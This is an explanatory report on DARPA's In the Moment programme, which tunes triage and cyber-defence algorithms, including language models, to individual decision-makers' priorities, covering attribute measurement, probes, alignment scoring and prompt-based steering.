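# Tuning decision algorithms to individual decision-makers under time pressure

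## Why tune a decision algorithm to one person?

Some algorithms take a description of a situation and choose a course of action. Engineers usually build them to reach the answer that experts agree on. When experts disagree, engineers can instead measure how one person tends to decide and set the algorithm to choose as that person would. Much of the work on this approach comes from In the Moment, a research programme that the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in 2022. Its main test case is triage, the process of deciding which casualties to treat or evacuate first when there is not enough care for all of them at once.

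*ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software that sets language models to different priorities, gives the example of a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, both of whom need treatment. The thief's injuries are worse, so a medic who prioritizes by severity treats the thief first. Another medic, equally well trained, may assess the injuries just as correctly but treat the other casualty first because they think the thief brought this on.

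An accuracy score cannot settle the medics' disagreement. It is the share of cases in which a decision matches an answer key, so it measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. If the key lists the thief, the second medic is wrong in every such case, and if it lists the other casualty, the first medic is. Adding test cases does not help, because no fact about the injuries would make the two medics agree. Grading by survival does not help either, because the second medic has already denied that survival is all that counts.

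Blame is contentious in medicine, but experts also disagree about triage choices that don't involve it. In a mass-casualty event, which overwhelms the available medical care, a medic has to choose between staying with the patients already found and searching for others who may be worse off, without knowing what the search would find. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measure a medic's leaning on this choice, which they call "search or stay", and how far a medic favours patients from the medic's own unit.

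### Difficult decisions, trust and delegation

In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, defined a difficult decision as one on which trusted decision-makers disagree and no right answer exists, made harder by uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values. Disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer, because some of the experts may be mistaken. But the case against accuracy scores depends only on the weaker and safer claim that there is no agreed answer to score against.

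Many triage decisions are not difficult in this sense. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets aside tasks that have a clear right or wrong answer. Tuning concerns the choices that remain open to a medically competent algorithm. An algorithm that cannot recognise a dangerous bleed needs better medical knowledge, whoever's priorities it follows.

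An attribute is a measurable tendency that shapes a person's difficult decisions, such as aversion to risk. The programme's papers call this a "key decision-maker attribute", or KDMA. In 2025 DARPA described attributes as separate from competence and expertise, and gave as examples a person's values, how much information the person needs before deciding, and how the person handles uncertainty. The boundary has moved. As late as October 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) listed subject-matter expertise among the human characteristics that developers might encode.

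An algorithmic decision-maker is a program that picks the course of action itself. A medic who delegates to one hands over the decision, while a medic who only takes advice from a program still decides, but needs time to weigh the advice. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the formal call for proposals, asked for strict delegation, with the human "off the loop", and excluded any approach that needs a person to make or supervise the difficult decisions in operation. Later accounts are less strict. In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek also expected semi-automated uses in which a human can override the algorithm, and the software company Kitware, one of the contractors, often writes of AI "recommendations". Evidence that people like an algorithm's recommendations is weaker evidence that they would let it decide for them.

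The word "trust" also needs a careful definition. DARPA adopted one from the management scholar Roger Mayer and colleagues, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The programme then narrowed this to the willingness to delegate a difficult decision. In ordinary speech and most questionnaires, trust is something a person states, usually as a rating. But a surgeon may rate a program highly and still keep the decision, or may be exhausted and hand it over to a program that inspires little confidence. It is clearer to use "trust" for the stated confidence and "delegation" for handing over the decision, and the programme's tests measure the two separately.

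Many of the algorithms in this field use a large language model. This is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions. Given a written description of two casualties and a list of options, the model can choose an option and write out reasons for it. Even without tuning, it favors some choices over others, and these tendencies match a given medic's only by accident. In the thief example from *ALIGN*, the baseline algorithm, which had no target, treated the thief first and cited the severity of the injuries. With the target set to a high value for "moral desert", the algorithm treated the other casualty first, giving that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

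### One person, a group or everybody

DARPA uses self-driving cars, which also face hard choices, as a contrast. A car maker can build acceptable levels of risk into the simulator that trains the car. Developers and policymakers have to agree on those levels beforehand, without the driver's input. This may be reasonable on roads, where the rules hardly change from day to day. But rules of engagement and a commander's intent change from one situation to the next, so values fixed during training could soon be wrong.

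A fixed algorithm can still misrepresent individual experts if it is set to their average or follows their majority. Suppose that five medics out of ten nearly always put the less blameworthy casualty first and the other five almost never do. An algorithm set to the average would do so about half the time, although none of the ten decides that way. If the medics were split six to four and the algorithm followed the majority, it would match the six and go against the four in every such case.

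DARPA found a better approach in medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ lies, so researchers compare a program's outlines with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the program's outlines fall within that range over many trials, it counts as comparable to a human. This test allows experts to differ without treating any of them as wrong. But it is lenient where experts differ a lot, and it offers little to a person at one end of the range who has to hand a decision to a program at the other end.

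DARPA's call for proposals describes a field hospital whose commander, a colonel trained as a trauma surgeon, would probably be accountable for every decision made there, including those of an autonomous system. DARPA argues that such a commander would let an algorithm act alone only if it were highly aligned with the commander personally. Alignment here means how closely an algorithm's choices match those of one person, which is much narrower than the usual sense of making AI systems behave acceptably towards people in general.

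The same document gives a second example, in which the algorithm does not copy the person using it. Soldiers with little medical training have to perform triage where someone was hit, with no doctor present. Their algorithm would copy a group of carefully chosen, experienced experts, and copying the soldiers would defeat the purpose. So "a trusted human" may be the person who delegates or someone that person has reason to trust. Statements from the teams lean towards the first reading. Viktoria Greanya, chief scientist at the contractor Parallax Advanced Research, says in Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* that the AI should be able to align with the specific person delegating to it. Alice Leung, who works on the programme at the contractor BBN, says in Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values* that a single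 trusted model for everyone is unlikely, because people decide differently, and that developers could tune an AI to an expert population or to one expert.

DARPA hypothesizes that algorithms that can be aligned to a particular person will make that person more willing to trust AI with difficult decisions, and it treats delegation as evidence of trust. The fact that people decide differently does not show that they would rather delegate to a copy of themselves. A medic who doubts his own judgement under fire might prefer an algorithm set to a better medic. Whether an algorithm ought to copy its user at all is a separate moral dispute.

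### The In the Moment programme

DARPA announced the programme on 3 March 2022 and published the call for proposals eleven days later. It planned a 24-month first phase on triage in small military units far from a hospital, and an 18-month second phase on mass-casualty events. A third phase, of about a year, depended on funding and on finding a government partner who wanted the technology. In the first phase, the algorithm had to match the largest cluster within a group of trusted experts. DARPA expected the evaluators to supply perhaps three to five experts, so the largest cluster might be two or three people. In the second phase, the algorithm had to match a single person. DARPA thought this might be harder, because one person varies less than a group does and so presents a smaller target.

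The work had four tasks, and DARPA named the teams for them in June 2023. Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology would find ways to identify and measure the attributes of human decision-makers. Kitware and Parallax would build the algorithms. CACI International would design and run the evaluation, and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security would handle policy and ethics with the Institute for Defense Analyses. To prevent a conflict of interest, the call for proposals had barred the evaluator from also working on measurement or algorithms. That is a safeguard, but DARPA pays everyone involved, and McVay's evaluation team presents its results jointly with researchers from BBN and Kitware.

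The plan's central test is a blind comparison. An aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm with no knowledge of the attributes, and a human triage professional serving as a control work through the same scenarios. Other triage professionals then read the decisions without knowing who or what made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. DARPA set numerical goals for this test and for two narrower ones.

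| What the evaluators measure | Goal for Phase 1 | Goal for Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for delegating to the aligned algorithm over the baseline | 60% | 85% |
| Correlation between the alignment score and people's trust ratings | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Where the tuned algorithm's attributes must fall | Within the largest cluster of the experts | Within one person's attributes |

The alignment score in the second row measures how closely an algorithm's choices match the human ones, notionally from 0 to 1. The correlation is an intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when two sets of scores agree perfectly. If the correlation were near zero, the alignment score would not indicate whom people trust.

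The first row concerns a choice between two algorithms, so indifference would produce 50%, and the first goal of 60% is only a modest lead. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the aim as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%, which would be a far larger claim. A medic who would rather not delegate to any machine can still prefer one algorithm to the other, and would count towards the 85%. Both figures date from 2022, although the call for proposals gives the second-phase goal as 80% in its text and 85% in its table. DARPA based the goals on research into how accurately nurses perform triage, which is odd because the programme starts from the premise that there are no right answers.

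Patrick Shafto had taken over as programme manager by October 2024, when DARPA released its podcast episode *When should machines decide?* The second phase began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. It kept the 85% goal, which McVay and colleagues report reaching in a triage test with military medical staff, and required the algorithms to match several attributes at once, including conflicting ones. It also added cyber defence, which was not in the original plan. DARPA explained the addition as part of a more systematic look at whether the approach generalises.

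Cyber defence has the right shape for this. A defender who finds a compromised server can restore it from a clean copy, which removes the intruder but interrupts the service, or can leave it running and risk a leak of data. Security specialists describe what is at stake as confidentiality, integrity (nobody alters the data without permission) and availability. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, work at Kitware and turned these priorities into settings. They start from a program that has already learned, by trial and error in a simulator, to defend a network, and that gives each possible action a probability. A second component favours the actions that protect the chosen priority. The software then mixes the two:

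$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ stands for the trained program's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{align}}$ for those of the second component. The defender ignores the priority when $\alpha$ is 0 and follows only the priority when $\alpha$ is 1. Operators can therefore change priorities without retraining, and an adaptive version switches between the two components as an attack unfolds. The method worked on simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines. However, its targets are general objectives that an operator might pick, and they are not based on a measured profile of a particular person. The paper is good evidence that developers can steer such an algorithm, but it does not show whether they can match it to an individual.

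DARPA has treated the choice of attributes as unsettled. In 2025 it opened a research competition for small businesses to support the programme. It told applicants that there was no standard set of attributes, and wrote, "We need to understand what to align to." CoVar, which won one of the contracts, plans a model of human-AI teaming that expresses attributes as probabilities.

On 1 December 2026, the web page for DARPA's *In the Moment* programme still described the work in the present tense. It lists four goals, including virtual-reality settings that reproduce the pressures of real decisions and a theory that predicts delegation across domains. The page uses "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI", but this reflects no change in the research. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 told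 federal agencies to adopt the new term and gave it the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The second phase was planned to run for eighteen months from April 2025, so it should have reached its planned length by October 2026. The page gives no results or closing date and does not mention a third phase.

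## How is one person's judgement measured and compared with an algorithm's?

To match an algorithm to a particular medic, researchers in the programme choose which attributes to measure, write probes (short scenarios that force a choice), and collect the medic's answers. They turn these answers into a profile of the medic's priorities that a program can use. The profile estimates where the medic stands on each attribute. The algorithm then answers probes too, and a formula converts the difference between its answers and the medic's into an alignment score.

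*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how one version of this procedure developed at Soar Technology, one of the two contractors that DARPA chose for measurement. Over three studies in twelve months, the team changed the attributes, the number of probes, and the profile's form and scoring, mostly because the earlier version had not worked well enough.

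### Choosing the attributes

Researchers can't observe an attribute directly, so they start by guessing which tendencies divide experts. Cohn and colleagues consulted a retired army colonel, a physician who had served as a NATO force surgeon. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, drew on the psychological literature and on interviews with triage experts. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that the attributes should also predict trust. An attribute could describe people well without predicting trust. For example, medics might differ sharply over whether to search for more casualties but not care much whether an algorithm shares their view.

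The main attributes in the programme's published work are these:

| Attribute | What a person with a high score tends to do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Keeps to the rules even at a cost in time or distress | Hu and colleagues |
| Fairness | Gives no patient extra weight for identity, group or past conduct | Hu and colleagues |
| Risk aversion | Accepts a somewhat worse average result to narrow the range of possible results | Hu and colleagues |
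| Continuing care | Stays with the present patient instead of moving supplies and time to a new one | Hu and colleagues |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or did not cause their own injury | Hu and colleagues |
| Utilitarianism | Seeks the best total result, even if some patients go without care that would hardly help them | Hu and colleagues |
| Lives saved | Treats several casualties who can survive before one who is in the worst condition | Cohn and colleagues |
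| Quality of life | Favours patients who will probably function well after treatment | Cohn and colleagues |
| Merit focus | Ranks patients by how far they are to blame for the situation | McVay and colleagues |
| Affiliation focus | Favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit | McVay and colleagues |
| Personal safety | Protects himself or herself first when triage becomes dangerous | McVay and colleagues |
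| Search or stay | Leaves the present patients to look for others | McVay and colleagues |

Several of these are older attributes under new names. Merit focus is close to moral desert, and search or stay is roughly continuing care with the scale reversed. But similar labels can also refer to different attributes. Cohn and colleagues call their lives-saved attribute both "Volume of Life" and "Value of Life". In *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making*, Phillips, Tanaka and Woods, also at Soar Technology, use "Value" for the tendency to treat some people's lives as worth more than others'. A medic who cares only about the number of survivors would score high on Cohn's scale and low on Phillips's.

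Two of the attributes also conflict by definition. Hu and colleagues define fairness in a way that rules out weighing a patient's past actions, which moral desert requires. A person therefore can't score high on both, and an algorithm with both as targets would have contradictory instructions. More data would not resolve the conflict.

It is harder to separate attributes from competence. Phillips and colleagues measure an attribute called "Denial", the willingness to withhold or withdraw care. In their approximate published figures, medically trained respondents averaged 5.6 on a ten-point scale and laypeople 3.4. The sample is tiny, and they rightly ran no statistical comparison. But an obvious explanation for the difference is medical knowledge rather than values, since a physician may recognise a hopeless injury that a layperson tries to treat. Two people could then make the same choice,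 one because of their priorities and the other because they didn't know the injury was hopeless.

### Writing probes and collecting choices

Cognitive scientists wrote the answer options for Hu and colleagues' dataset of 62 scenarios so that each expresses either a high or a low value of an attribute. Each author labelled the options, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The method comes from moral psychology, where researchers have long used forced-choice dilemmas to see which of two values a person gives up. The scenarios cover the attributes unevenly, with 21 for utilitarianism and only three for protocol focus.

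Hu and colleagues wanted the link between option and label to be obvious to a human reader. This makes the labels more dependable, but respondents can often see what the researchers want to know. A medic who realises that a question is about favouritism towards comrades may give the answer the rules require. This risk is probably greatest for affiliation focus and personal safety, where one of the answers is embarrassing.

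*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical probe from the programme. An army medic has two new patients and is under orders to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally. One is a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries, and the other is an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. On an attribute called "ingroup bias", treating the comrade first scores 100 and treating the enemy first scores 10.

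It isn't clear that either number is right for this answer. A medic might choose the comrade because internal bleeding is harder to control, or might choose the enemy out of obedience to the order rather than impartiality. One answer can't separate these motives, but a set of probes could if its writers varied the injuries and the orders while keeping the two patients' allegiances the same. Researchers need many probes because people are inconsistent and because every probe measures something besides the attribute it is meant to measure.

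Cohn and colleagues used questionnaires to measure stable traits such as risk aversion, frugality and deference to rules. They also used computer-based probes, which presented a series of events facing a combat medic under uncertainty and time pressure. In one probe that they reproduce, the participant sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action.

The researchers divide a decision into three stages (understanding the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out) and aimed their probes at the second. This is sensible if the purpose is to isolate priorities. But a medic's choices in the field also depend on what the medic notices and whether the medic sticks to the plan, and a profile from these probes contains little about either.

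In the team's second study, participants often didn't understand the casualties' conditions well enough to apply whatever strategy they had, so the team added a severity score that combines a patient's visible vital signs into an estimate of how bad the injuries are. The score gave everyone the same estimate of the medical facts without telling them whom to treat, so differences in their choices were more likely to reflect different priorities. This partly deals with the problem of competence, although a medic in the field would have to make that estimate alone.

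### Building a profile

In Cohn and colleagues' first study, ten participants, some with medical training, went through three scenarios and produced 28 probe responses. Experts scored the responses on three attributes: denial of care, quality of life, and the priority given to the military mission. The responses formed clusters, and Cohn and colleagues concluded that researchers can systematically capture individual decision-making styles.

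Phillips and colleagues almost certainly describe the same pilot, and their account makes the evidence look weaker. The team used laypeople for five of the ten participants because time was short. The 28 responses were whole treatment plans, three from each person except a nurse who finished only one. In one scenario, a roadside bomb injures several soldiers and an intelligence officer whom the squad must bring back to base. The officer has an eye injury and stable vital signs, while another casualty has a partly severed leg and is getting worse fast, so a respondent who treats the officer early seems to put the mission first.

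One of the three authors read all the plans and assigned every score, and no second rater checked them. The published figures are also synthetic approximations of the real ones. Phillips and colleagues say that their findings are unlikely to hold beyond this dataset and that a proper study would need several raters. Clusters in such data may partly reflect one rater's habit of scoring a person's three plans alike. The pilot achieved its stated purpose of showing that the team could produce numbers from triage decisions, but it is poor evidence that the numbers describe the decision-makers.

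Cohn and colleagues' early analyses suggested that a usable profile needs answers to 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario. In the second study they had about twelve probes for each attribute, which they judged too few, and in the third they cut each scenario to six probes.

The fewer probes a medic answers, the less accurate the measurement is likely to be. Suppose a medic would take the lives-saving option on 60% of all possible probes of a certain kind. With 40 probes drawn at random, the observed share would typically be about 8 percentage points away from the true one. With 12 probes the typical error is about 14 points, and with six it is 20. A medic with a moderate leaning could easily appear to have a strong one or none. Probes that separate people unusually well would reduce the error, but the team would have to show that its probes do this.

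Instead of asking for more answers, Cohn and colleagues turned the few they had into a probability distribution by kernel density estimation. Each answer has a value on the attribute's scale. The method places a small, smooth bump at each value and adds the bumps together, so that the curve is high where the person's answers crowd and low where there are few. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the values of the $n$ answers, the estimated density at a point $x$ is

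$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump, often a bell curve, and $h$ is its width. A small $h$ gives a row of spikes that would change with the next few answers. A large $h$ gives a broad hump, and then everybody's profile looks much the same. The curve does not contain any information that was missing from the answers, and a smooth curve drawn through six of them can look more certain than it is.

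A distribution can show differences between decision-makers that an average hides. If one medic always picks the middle option and another alternates between the two extremes, their averages are equal but their distributions differ. A distribution can also show that a person with a strong leaning sometimes departs from it.

Cohn and colleagues chose distributions after a small internal test compared them with single-number targets. With single numbers, alignment scores fell mostly between 0.3 and 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, even when the team had written an algorithm's decisions to be ideal. With distributions, the scores spread out. The low scores for ideal decisions are the more important result because they show that the single-number score was wrong in a case where the team knew the answer. The wider spread is less informative, since anyone can spread scores out by changing the formula.

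The programme still used single-number targets in 2025, when Adams and colleagues scored them with a different formula that gives an algorithm full marks whenever its average choice equals the target. The squeeze that Cohn and colleagues found therefore came from how their test scored single-number targets, not from the use of such targets in general.

### Computing an alignment score

The simplest score counts matches. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) uses three target decision-makers with different tolerance for risk. The algorithm gets 1 for each choice that matches the target's and 0 otherwise, and the results are averaged over the probes. Hu and colleagues use a similar score, but compare the algorithm's choice with the option labelled high or low instead of a real person's choice. A match score is easy to understand, but it gives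 a near miss the same score as a complete reversal.

Adams and colleagues measure a gap instead. They average the attribute values of everything the algorithm chose and compare this with the target:

$$\text{score} = 1-\left|\,\text{average value of the choices}-\text{target}\,\right|$$

This works only if both quantities range from 0 to 1. The printed formula omits the absolute-value bars. Without them, an algorithm that fell short of its target would score more than 1, so the formula is presumably meant to use the size of the gap.

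Cohn and colleagues compare whole distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let $P$ be the person's distribution and $Q$ the algorithm's, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the shares of choices that fall at level $i$. The first step is to average the two into a midpoint, $m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$. The divergence then measures how far each distribution lies from the midpoint and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

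A level that has zero probability in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no levels. The order of the two distributions doesn't affect the result. For smooth curves, such as those from kernel density estimation, integrals replace the sums.

Suppose that a medic's choices fall at the low, middle and high levels of an attribute in the proportions (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and that a tuned algorithm's proportions are (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.1, 0.35, 0.55). At the low level both sums contribute nothing, because the medic and the algorithm agree there. The medic's sum is

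$$0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.35}+0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.55}\approx-0.0667+0.0753=0.0086$$

and the algorithm's, worked out in the same way, is about 0.0083. Their mean is about 0.008. For a baseline algorithm with proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the two sums are about 0.192 and 0.168, and the divergence is about 0.18, more than twenty times as large.

Users want a score that rises with similarity, so the divergence has to be reversed. Cohn and colleagues say they derive their alignment score from the divergence but do not give the formula for this step. The obvious choice is to subtract the divergence from 1. Another is to subtract its square root instead, which behaves more like an ordinary distance. The table applies both to the example. It also adds a third algorithm that never picks the middle level, and includes the gap score, with the levels counted as 0, 0.5 and 1 and the medic's average as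 the target.

| Algorithm | Low, middle, high | Gap score | Divergence | 1 minus divergence | 1 minus its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Baseline | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Extremes only | 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The two conversions rank the algorithms in the same order but space their scores differently. A reader might think a baseline algorithm was nearly good enough if its score was 0.82, but probably not if it was 0.58. The spacing also affects analyses that fit a straight line between alignment and trust, as the programme's do. Without the conversion formula, outsiders can't compare different teams' scores.

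The two measures disagree more deeply about the third algorithm. Its gap score is perfect because its average equals the medic's, but its divergence from the medic is as large as the baseline's. Neither result seems right. The third algorithm chooses only the extremes, so it misrepresents a medic who often takes the middle course, but it leans the same way as the medic, while the baseline takes the low option half the time. The divergence doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the order of the levels. If a medic always chose the high level, an algorithm that always chose the middle and one that always chose the low would both have a divergence of 1. Smoothing helps somewhat, since the bumps of neighbouring levels overlap. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the levels are. Hu and colleagues considered it but could not use it, because the answer options in their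 dataset have no natural order.

Gap scores and divergences also pool a person's choices, so unlike the plain match score, they don't track which choice belonged to which probe. Suppose a medic follows a firm rule that yields the high option on 60% of probes, and an algorithm picks the high option at random 60% of the time. Over a long series, their distributions are identical and their divergence is practically zero, but they disagree on 48% of the probes. A medic handing over a particular patient would presumably care more about that disagreement than about the matching distributions.

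People may well decide by such rules. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should mirror how its users reason. They point out that many computational models assume a person adds up weighted considerations. But when researchers interviewed people about such choices, many described rules with thresholds. In triage, someone might favour comrades only until a stranger's condition passes a certain point. An attribute score would record this as a moderate preference for comrades with a lot of variation, although the person isn't wavering. Researchers could find the threshold by changing one feature at a time across a series of probes, but this again takes more than six probes.

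### Calibrating against other people

All these scores depend on the values that researchers assign to each option. After their third study, Cohn and colleagues concluded that fixed values from experts could be biased and that quality of life in particular needed better scoring. They replaced the experts' values with evidence about what people choose.

The team used a larger group of people as a calibration population. Each member first answered simplified trade-offs, which measured where they stood on an attribute, and then answered the realistic probes. From the two sets of answers, the team could estimate how likely a person with a given attribute value is to pick each option in each realistic probe. When a newcomer answers the realistic probes, the team looks for the attribute value that best fits their answers. An algorithm can answer the same probes and receive a value on the same scale.

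In an invented example, 80% of people with a strong lives-saved priority choose option A on a certain probe, as do 40% of people with a weak one. A newcomer's choice of A therefore doubles the odds that they have a strong priority. If the odds were even to begin with, three such answers on independent probes raise them to eight to one, or a probability of about 89%. If 90% of both groups chose A on another probe, that answer would give no information about the newcomer's priority, even if an expert had confidently labelled A as the high option.

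Calibration is the most convincing improvement Cohn and colleagues describe, because it tests the labels and makes better use of a small number of answers. It assumes that an option means the same thing when a newcomer chooses it as when the calibration group did. This could fail if civilian paramedics supplied the calibration and a combat medic used the algorithm. The medic might leave a casualty because of enemy fire, whereas a paramedic's choice to do so would reflect their priorities. The simplified trade-offs also serve as the standard for everything else, so any distortion in them affects every later profile.

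The calibration group only supplies the scale, and the target can be a person quite unlike anyone in it. In DARPA's original plan (2022), the target was the group of trusted experts itself.

When Cohn and colleagues recalculated the third study with calibrated profiles, alignment predicted trust for quality of life as well as for lives saved. Before, it had predicted trust only for lives saved. They developed the method after seeing the first result and applied it to the same answers. That is a reasonable way to find a better measure, but they would need to test it on a new group of participants to confirm that it is better.

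### Predicting what a person does

A profile could describe a medic's answers perfectly and still be a poor guide to the medic's behaviour, because reading about two casualties and picking from a list is very different from treating one while the other shouts. Phillips and colleagues raise this objection to their own scenarios, which allowed only one round of decisions and had respondents select treatments from menus. Real triage takes many rounds, as patients get worse and supplies run out.

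The programme's evaluators addressed the objection with virtual reality. McVay and colleagues used attribute assessments to predict how people would behave in an "open world" simulation, which was more immersive and did not limit participants to a short list of answers. They report that the assessments predicted the order in which people treated casualties, their evacuation decisions, the priority tags they gave, effects of proximity, and their responses when the simulation introduced a threat.

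This is the right kind of test, and the variety of behaviour makes it less likely that the attributes exist only on the questionnaire. But McVay and colleagues list the effects without saying how large they were, how many people took part or which attribute predicted which behaviour. The size of the effects matters a great deal for tuning. A correlation of 0.3 between affiliation focus and the order of treatment, for instance, would be a respectable finding in psychology but would account for only about 9% of the variation between people. It would show that medics who favour comrades on the questionnaire tend to do so in the simulation, but an algorithm set to one medic's profile could still be wrong about that medic quite often.

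Kman, Way and colleagues' *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Accuracy* is a separate study from this validation, though both used virtual reality and involved some of the same researchers. It put first responders through a simulated subway bombing and assessed how well they stopped bleeding and sorted casualties by an established triage method. Those tasks have right answers, so the study provides no evidence about attributes, though it does show that the researchers have a workable simulator.

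### Putting the same choice to the same person again

Tuning also assumes that the medic who answered the probes in training will have the same priorities some months later. Cohn and colleagues define attributes as stable traits, but distinguish a trait from its expression to allow for changes in behaviour. In their example, a medic's high priority on saving lives stays the same while the medic first treats the casualties with the best chances and then, once enough of them are safe, turns to the critical ones.

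The distinction is plausible in this case, but if researchers can explain any surprising choice as the same trait in a new context, no set of choices could count as evidence that the trait is unstable. They would need to predict when the medic will switch, then check whether that happens. A more direct check is to ask the same question twice.

The best studies of this kind concern the allocation of kidneys, where, as in triage, two patients need something only one can have. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two experiments, with 30 and 82 participants, in which people chose between pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some of the pairs were repeated in every session. The subtitle calls the result "A Problem with Computational Elicitation Methods", since such methods usually question each person once and treat the answers as settled.

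When a person changes their answer, it may be a slip of attention or a real change of mind. Asking more questions would average out the slips, but a change of mind makes the old profile obsolete. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses a design that helps to tell the two apart. Participants took part in five sessions, up to three days apart, and compared patients who differed in eight ways, including years of life to be gained, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. A person who answers the same comparison differently within one session has probably not changed their moral views in that time. If the answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, a change of view is the likelier explanation.

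Interviews suggest how such changes happen. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their opinion about whether some feature of a patient mattered while they were reasoning about it, so measuring their judgement changed it. Two changed their minds when the interviewer asked why dependent children were important. Another came to see a patient's expected working hours as a sign of quality of life after the transplant, and so began to use them. The interviews also showed that people can be inconsistent because a description leaves something out, and they may fill the gap with different assumptions on different days. The severity scores that Cohn and colleagues added to their probes should reduce this.

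Kidney allocation is a slow decision, and many of the people in these studies were members of the public recruited online. Experienced medics might judge more consistently because they have faced such choices before, or less consistently because they have to hurry. The programme's published results don't show which. McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between tuned and baseline algorithms is greater than the variation in human attribute scores. They don't specify whether this is variation between people or in one person measured twice, and only the second would show that a profile lasts.

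Inconsistency also limits how closely any algorithm can match a person. Suppose that on some type of probe a medic gives his usual answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, independently on each occasion. If researchers asked him twice, his two answers would agree 82% of the time. An algorithm that always gave his usual answer would match him 90% of the time, and no algorithm could do better. A match score of 88% would be close to the maximum for this medic, but 12 points below it for a perfectly consistent one.

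An algorithm's divergence from a medic can also be judged against how much the medic's own profile changes over time. *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a page of Tangent Works' software documentation, describes a common use of the measure, checking whether a variable's distribution has stayed the same over time. Researchers could check a medic this way by building one profile in January and another in March. If the divergence between the two were 0.05, the tuned algorithm, at 0.008 in the worked example, would be closer to the January profile than the medic's own March profile was. Reducing the algorithm's divergence further would serve no purpose, but the baseline's 0.18 would still be clearly too high.

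## How can a language model be set to one person's priorities?

Once researchers have a medic's profile, they need a way to make a language model choose accordingly. They have too few triage decisions to retrain a model for each medic, so Hu and colleagues put the target profile in the model's instructions instead. Two later methods also avoid retraining. In comparative regression, the model rates the options, and ordinary arithmetic on those ratings determines the choice. In DecisionFlow, the model breaks the decision into facts and weights before it chooses. DARPA's programme funded all three. Kitware led the work on prompting and comparative regression, and a group at the University of Illinois developed DecisionFlow.

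### Describing the target in the prompt

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers. For each of their six attributes, Hu and colleagues wrote one prompt for a high target and one for a low target. Each prompt defines the attribute and describes how a person at that end of the scale decides. The model then reads the scenario, writes out its reasoning and gives the number of its chosen option.

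*ALIGN* reproduces a pair of such prompts for moral desert. Under the high prompt, the model should send resources "preferentially toward patients who have demonstrated moral merit", such as people hurt while helping others. Under the low prompt, it should decide by medical urgency or other factors unrelated to conduct, so a low target means indifference to merit rather than a preference for the guilty.

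Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Researchers often deal with this by running the model several times and taking a majority vote. Hu and colleagues also ran it with the opposite prompt and subtracted those votes. An option $o$ gets the score

$$v(o)=n_{\text{target}}(o)-n_{\text{opposite}}(o)$$

where each $n$ is the number of times, out of five, that the model picked the option under that prompt.

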